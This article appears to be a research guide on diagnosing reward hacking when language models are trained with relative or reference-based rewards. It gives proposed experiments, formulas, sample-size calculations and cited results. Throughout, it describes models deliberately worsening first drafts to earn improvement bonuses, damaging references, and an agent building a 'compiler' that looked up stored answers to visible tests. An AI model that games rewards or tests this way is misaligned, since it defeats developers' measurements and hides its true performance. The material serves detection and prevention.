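All four versions need the same sigmoid, or the experiment could not separate the effect of a reference from the effect of a cap. A plain difference would not work for the fixed references, because GRPO would give it the same advantages as the absolute reward. The constant 6 should match the average score of the references.

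After training, a different judge would score summaries of new documents one at a time, without seeing any reference. The experimenters would run four tests on every version, and on the starting model to identify tendencies that existed before training.

1. **Remove the reference.** If the visible-reference policy gets much worse and the absolute policy doesn't, its quality depended on having something to beat. Both trained with a reference in the prompt, so the unfamiliar format alone would not explain the difference.
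2. **Change its strength.** The prompt would include a reference scoring 2, 6 or 10. A good example may help any model write better, so the question is whether quality rises more steeply with the strength of the reference in the visible-reference version than in the absolute one.
3. **Make it possible to damage.** The policy could edit the reference's text in some trials and only its recorded score in others. Trying this on a new kind of task, such as speeding up a program, would help to separate a general tendency to enlarge the gap from a habit tied to summaries.
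4. **Recombine the options.** The policies would learn to use tools A and B on one set of documents and C and D on another, as in the earlier example, and then choose between B and C. The absolute version would show how much of any preference for B comes from ordinary training.

The second test could also include documents too hard to summarise completely, to see whether an excellent reference leads a policy to invent the missing details.

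If the absolute and visible-reference versions behaved alike on all four tests, that would be good evidence that a fixed reference does little to change what a model values, even when the model can see it. I expect the movable version to differ most, because it is the only one in which training rewards damaging the reference.

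## How to check a training run for these failures

A developer can measure signs of many of these failures in an ordinary training run, without training several matched models. The checks below follow the order of the run.

| Stage | What to measure | Bad result | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | How the reward changes when the reference gets worse | It rises, and the policy can influence the reference | The reward's weights, and which outputs it credits |
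| During | The reference score and the new output's own score | The reference falls while the output hardly improves | Who produces the reference |
| During | Answers that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong | More corrections but fewer right first answers | The bonus for improvement |
| After | Revisions of frozen first drafts | The gains disappear | How training divides credit between drafts |
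| After | Quality with unfamiliar references, and with none | Quality drops | The mix of references used in training |
| After | Improvement on a private score | Only the training score improves | The judge or the tests |

### Before training: find the sign

The developer should first list everything the policy controls that can affect the reward, such as its final output, its earlier drafts, its choice of task and the settings of the machine that times its programs.

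*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives this step a formal basis. It draws a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. For example, a system that recommends posts can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. A first draft lies on such a path, but a stored reference does not, because no arrow leads from the policy to the reference.

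The diagram shows whether influencing the reference could pay, but the formula is needed to find the direction. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, warned that rewarding only the difference between two attempts could lead a model to spoil the first. They therefore added credit for the first attempt. With r as the share of tests a program passes, their reward was

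0.5r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) = r₂ − 0.5r₁

The first attempt's score still has a negative weight. The total reward is 1 if the first program fails every test and the second is perfect, but only 0.5 if both are perfect. Training credits both attempts with this total.

Cho and colleagues nevertheless report that first attempts improved. One likely reason is that their starting model hardly revised anything. Of its wrong second attempts, 93% were almost identical to the first. A policy that repeats its work still gains from a better first attempt. A negative weight is therefore a reason to change the reward or watch the run closely, but it doesn't guarantee a collapse.

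The sign can also differ between cases. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to answer a question, argue against their own answer and then decide whether to change it. The reward gives 1 for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for judging the challenge correctly. The final answer counts double if the first answer and the challenge were both wrong. When the final answer and the judgement are both right, the totals are:

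| First answer | Challenge | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 |

A wrong first answer never raises the total here, but in the last row it doesn't lower it either. Abbasloo and Cheng say they had seen models make their first answers worse to have something to correct, so they checked for this during training.

### During training: log both scores

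The change in the gap between an output and its reference has two parts:

change in gap = change in output's score − change in reference score

The chart experiment by Tang and colleagues shows why the developer needs both terms. Adding a small bonus for improving on the first draft had this effect:

| | First draft | Second draft | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 81.8 | 83.9 | 2.1 |
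| With the bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 17.6 |
| Contribution to the wider gap | 15.1 | 0.4 | 15.5 |

About 97% of the increase came from worse first drafts. These figures compare two finished runs, but the same subtraction works for two checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from one run.

The log should contain the raw scores for a fixed set of prompts, not just the advantages, because an algorithm that subtracts the group average makes advantages average 0 however good or bad the outputs are. Logging how often the new output copies the reference also helps. In Abbasloo and Cheng's experiment, the final answer matched the challenger's 69% of the time when only the first answer earned a reward, and about 40% of the time in versions that also rewarded judging the challenge correctly.

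### Counting corrections and spoiled answers

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Kumar and colleagues report two transition counts: the share of all problems that go from wrong to right between attempts, and the share that go from right to wrong. The first attempt's accuracy plus the first count minus the second gives the final accuracy. Their results on mathematics were:

| | First attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Second attempt right |
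|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

Training mainly taught the model to stop changing right answers to wrong ones. You couldn't see this from the net change in accuracy alone, which can also be small even when many answers change. When Kumar and colleagues used a prompting method called Self-Refine on programming problems, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points between attempts, but 9.8% of the programs went from wrong to right and 11.0% from right to wrong.

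Transition counts can make a damaged first draft look like a success. In the chart experiment, the bonus led most second drafts to score higher than the first drafts. The developer has to read the counts alongside the first draft's score.

Abbasloo and Cheng use a decomposition that combines the two. It separates the effect of starting from a different mix of right and wrong answers from the effect of handling each kind better. Their version also takes account of whether the challenge was right, but a simpler one works for the SCoRe results. Before training, the model kept 70.0% of its right answers and fixed 9.7% of its wrong ones. Afterwards, it kept 97.7% and fixed 14.5%. The 23.0-point rise in final accuracy then splits into

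better first attempts: 0.074 × (0.700 − 0.097) = 4.5 points

better revision: 0.600 × (0.977 − 0.700) + 0.400 × (0.145 − 0.097) = 18.5 points

A policy that plants easy mistakes would show a loss on the first line and a large gain on the second. With Qwen3-8B, Abbasloo and Cheng's method gained 1.3 points on the first line and 11.1 on the second, so the improvement did not come from making first answers worse.

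### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in the first draft's pass rate from 60% to 55%. The test should catch a real fall of this size 80% of the time (80% power) and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If each checkpoint gets its own random prompts, the number needed per checkpoint is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45] / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

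The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Large failures can be detected with far fewer prompts. In the chart experiment, the share of first drafts that ran was 91.8% without the bonus and 64.5% with it. By the same formula, about 32 prompts would be enough to detect a difference that large.

Reusing the same prompts at both checkpoints usually reduces the number. Some prompts are hard for both versions of the model, and comparing each prompt's result with its own earlier result removes that shared difficulty. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this case, which subtracts a term for the correlation between the two sets of results. With a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs about 765 prompts:

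| Correlation | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0% | 22.0% | 1,530 |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 9.8% | 765 |

The net fall is 5 points in both rows, but the second has fewer unrelated changes to obscure it. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of prompts needed by a factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns that multiplying the result from common sample-size calculators by one minus the correlation can give half the correct number, which here would be about 383.

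Several answers to the same prompt are not independent samples. Abbasloo and Cheng sampled eight answers to each of 327 questions and calculated their margins of error from 327 groups, not 2,616 separate results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such grouped data.

Extra answers can still reduce the noise from sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two training runs on 500 software problems. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the measured difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. But an average responds more slowly to a sudden collapse.

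A steady curve on one set of prompts can also be misleading. Wang points out that it shows the noise from sampling answers but not how much the results would change with different questions. Frequent testing also causes false alarms, because 20 separate tests at the 5% level produce one on average even if nothing changes. A developer who tests every checkpoint therefore needs a stricter threshold.

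### After training: freeze, replace and remove the reference

To test revision separately from drafting, the developer can have the starting model and the trained model revise the same stored first drafts. If the trained model does better only when it revises its own drafts, the gain probably came from a change in the drafts, and their scores show whether they got better or worse. If it does better only on the stored drafts, that suggests it learned to fix mistakes it no longer makes, as the imitation-trained model did in the SCoRe study.

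Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the same fixed first answers and challenges. Their trained models still beat the starting models by 6.2 to 14.1 points, while none of the alternatives they tested, including SCoRe, gained more than 1.4. SCoRe had raised the final accuracy of Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model, by 11.6 points when each model worked from its own answers and challenges. With the fixed material, accuracy fell by 0.8 points against one challenger and rose by 1.4 against the other. Planted mistakes can't explain the missing gain, because SCoRe had also raised first-answer accuracy, from 27.0% to 32.9%. SCoRe was not designed for answering challenges, so this result doesn't show how well it corrects errors in general.

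The developer should also test the model against references that were not used in training. Abbasloo and Cheng's models were trained against their own challenges, so their scores could have risen because those challenges became weaker. Against a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-8B's final accuracy rose from 60.5% before training to 73.2% after, which rules out that explanation. The gain also held against almost all of 15 outside models.

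Total accuracy can rise even as a model gets worse at correcting its wrong answers when challenged. After training, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 88.9% of the time when its first answer was right and the challenge was wrong, up from 53.3%. But when its first answer was wrong and the challenge was right, it ended on the right answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Checks for spoiled first answers and copying would miss this decline, so the developer has to measure both cases.

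Finally, the developer can run the previous section's test on a single training run by removing the reference and comparing the trained model with the starting model. If the trained model's quality falls much more than the starting model's, training on some prompts without a reference might help. If the trained model instead does poor work against unfamiliar weak references, that is a reason to use stronger references or an absolute reward.

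### Public and private scores

None of these tests helps much if the policy has learned to exploit the judge. A developer can look for this by keeping a private score that training never uses. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, describe two measures of this kind, which they tested on AI agents that repeatedly rewrote programs to raise a public score:

- The hacking rate is the share of tasks on which the public score improves and the private score doesn't.
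- The hacking gap is the improvement in the public score minus the improvement in the private one, each as a fraction of its starting value.

If the public score rises by 50% and the private one by 5%, the hacking gap is 0.45, but the task doesn't count towards the hacking rate.

For 43 graphics-chip tasks, the public score was the speed of the program alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The hacking rate was 73.8% on these tasks and 46.8% on 10 algorithm problems, where the private score used more test cases. On the chip tasks, the gap between the public and private success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The hacking rate and the gap can rank models differently. Of the three models tested on the chip tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hacking rate but the largest average gap.

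"Hacking" is a broad label for these results. If a program accounts for 2% of a model's training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which small slowdowns elsewhere could cancel. The agents were searching for better programs and their parameters didn't change, so the rates don't predict what training would produce.

Zhao and colleagues' main benchmark measures the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests. One agent built a "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search had already found a real compiler but rejected it because it passed only 53% of the visible tests. A gap can also come from honest oversights. Another compiler, which an AI model wrote under human supervision and without using the benchmark, had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs.

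*BAITBENCH* (2026) found that most agents' results were at least slightly worse on held-out data. Some gap is therefore normal, which supports comparing the gap with the starting model's instead of with zero. The gap was much larger in runs judged to be reward hacking, but the judge had seen the held-out scores, so this is not independent evidence that a large gap indicates reward hacking.

If the gap grows during training, the developer should reconsider the judge or stop earlier. Adding visible tests does not reliably shrink the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

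### What the checks cannot show

A stable reference score does not show what the model values. If the reference is stored, its score will stay the same whatever the model learns. If the reference is movable, the policy may not have discovered how to damage it, or another part of the reward may have penalised the damage enough to prevent it. In each case, the model might still damage a reference in a new setting where it would gain by doing so. Testing for this requires giving models the opportunity. Finding out whether the relative reward caused the behaviour requires the matched training runs described in the previous section.
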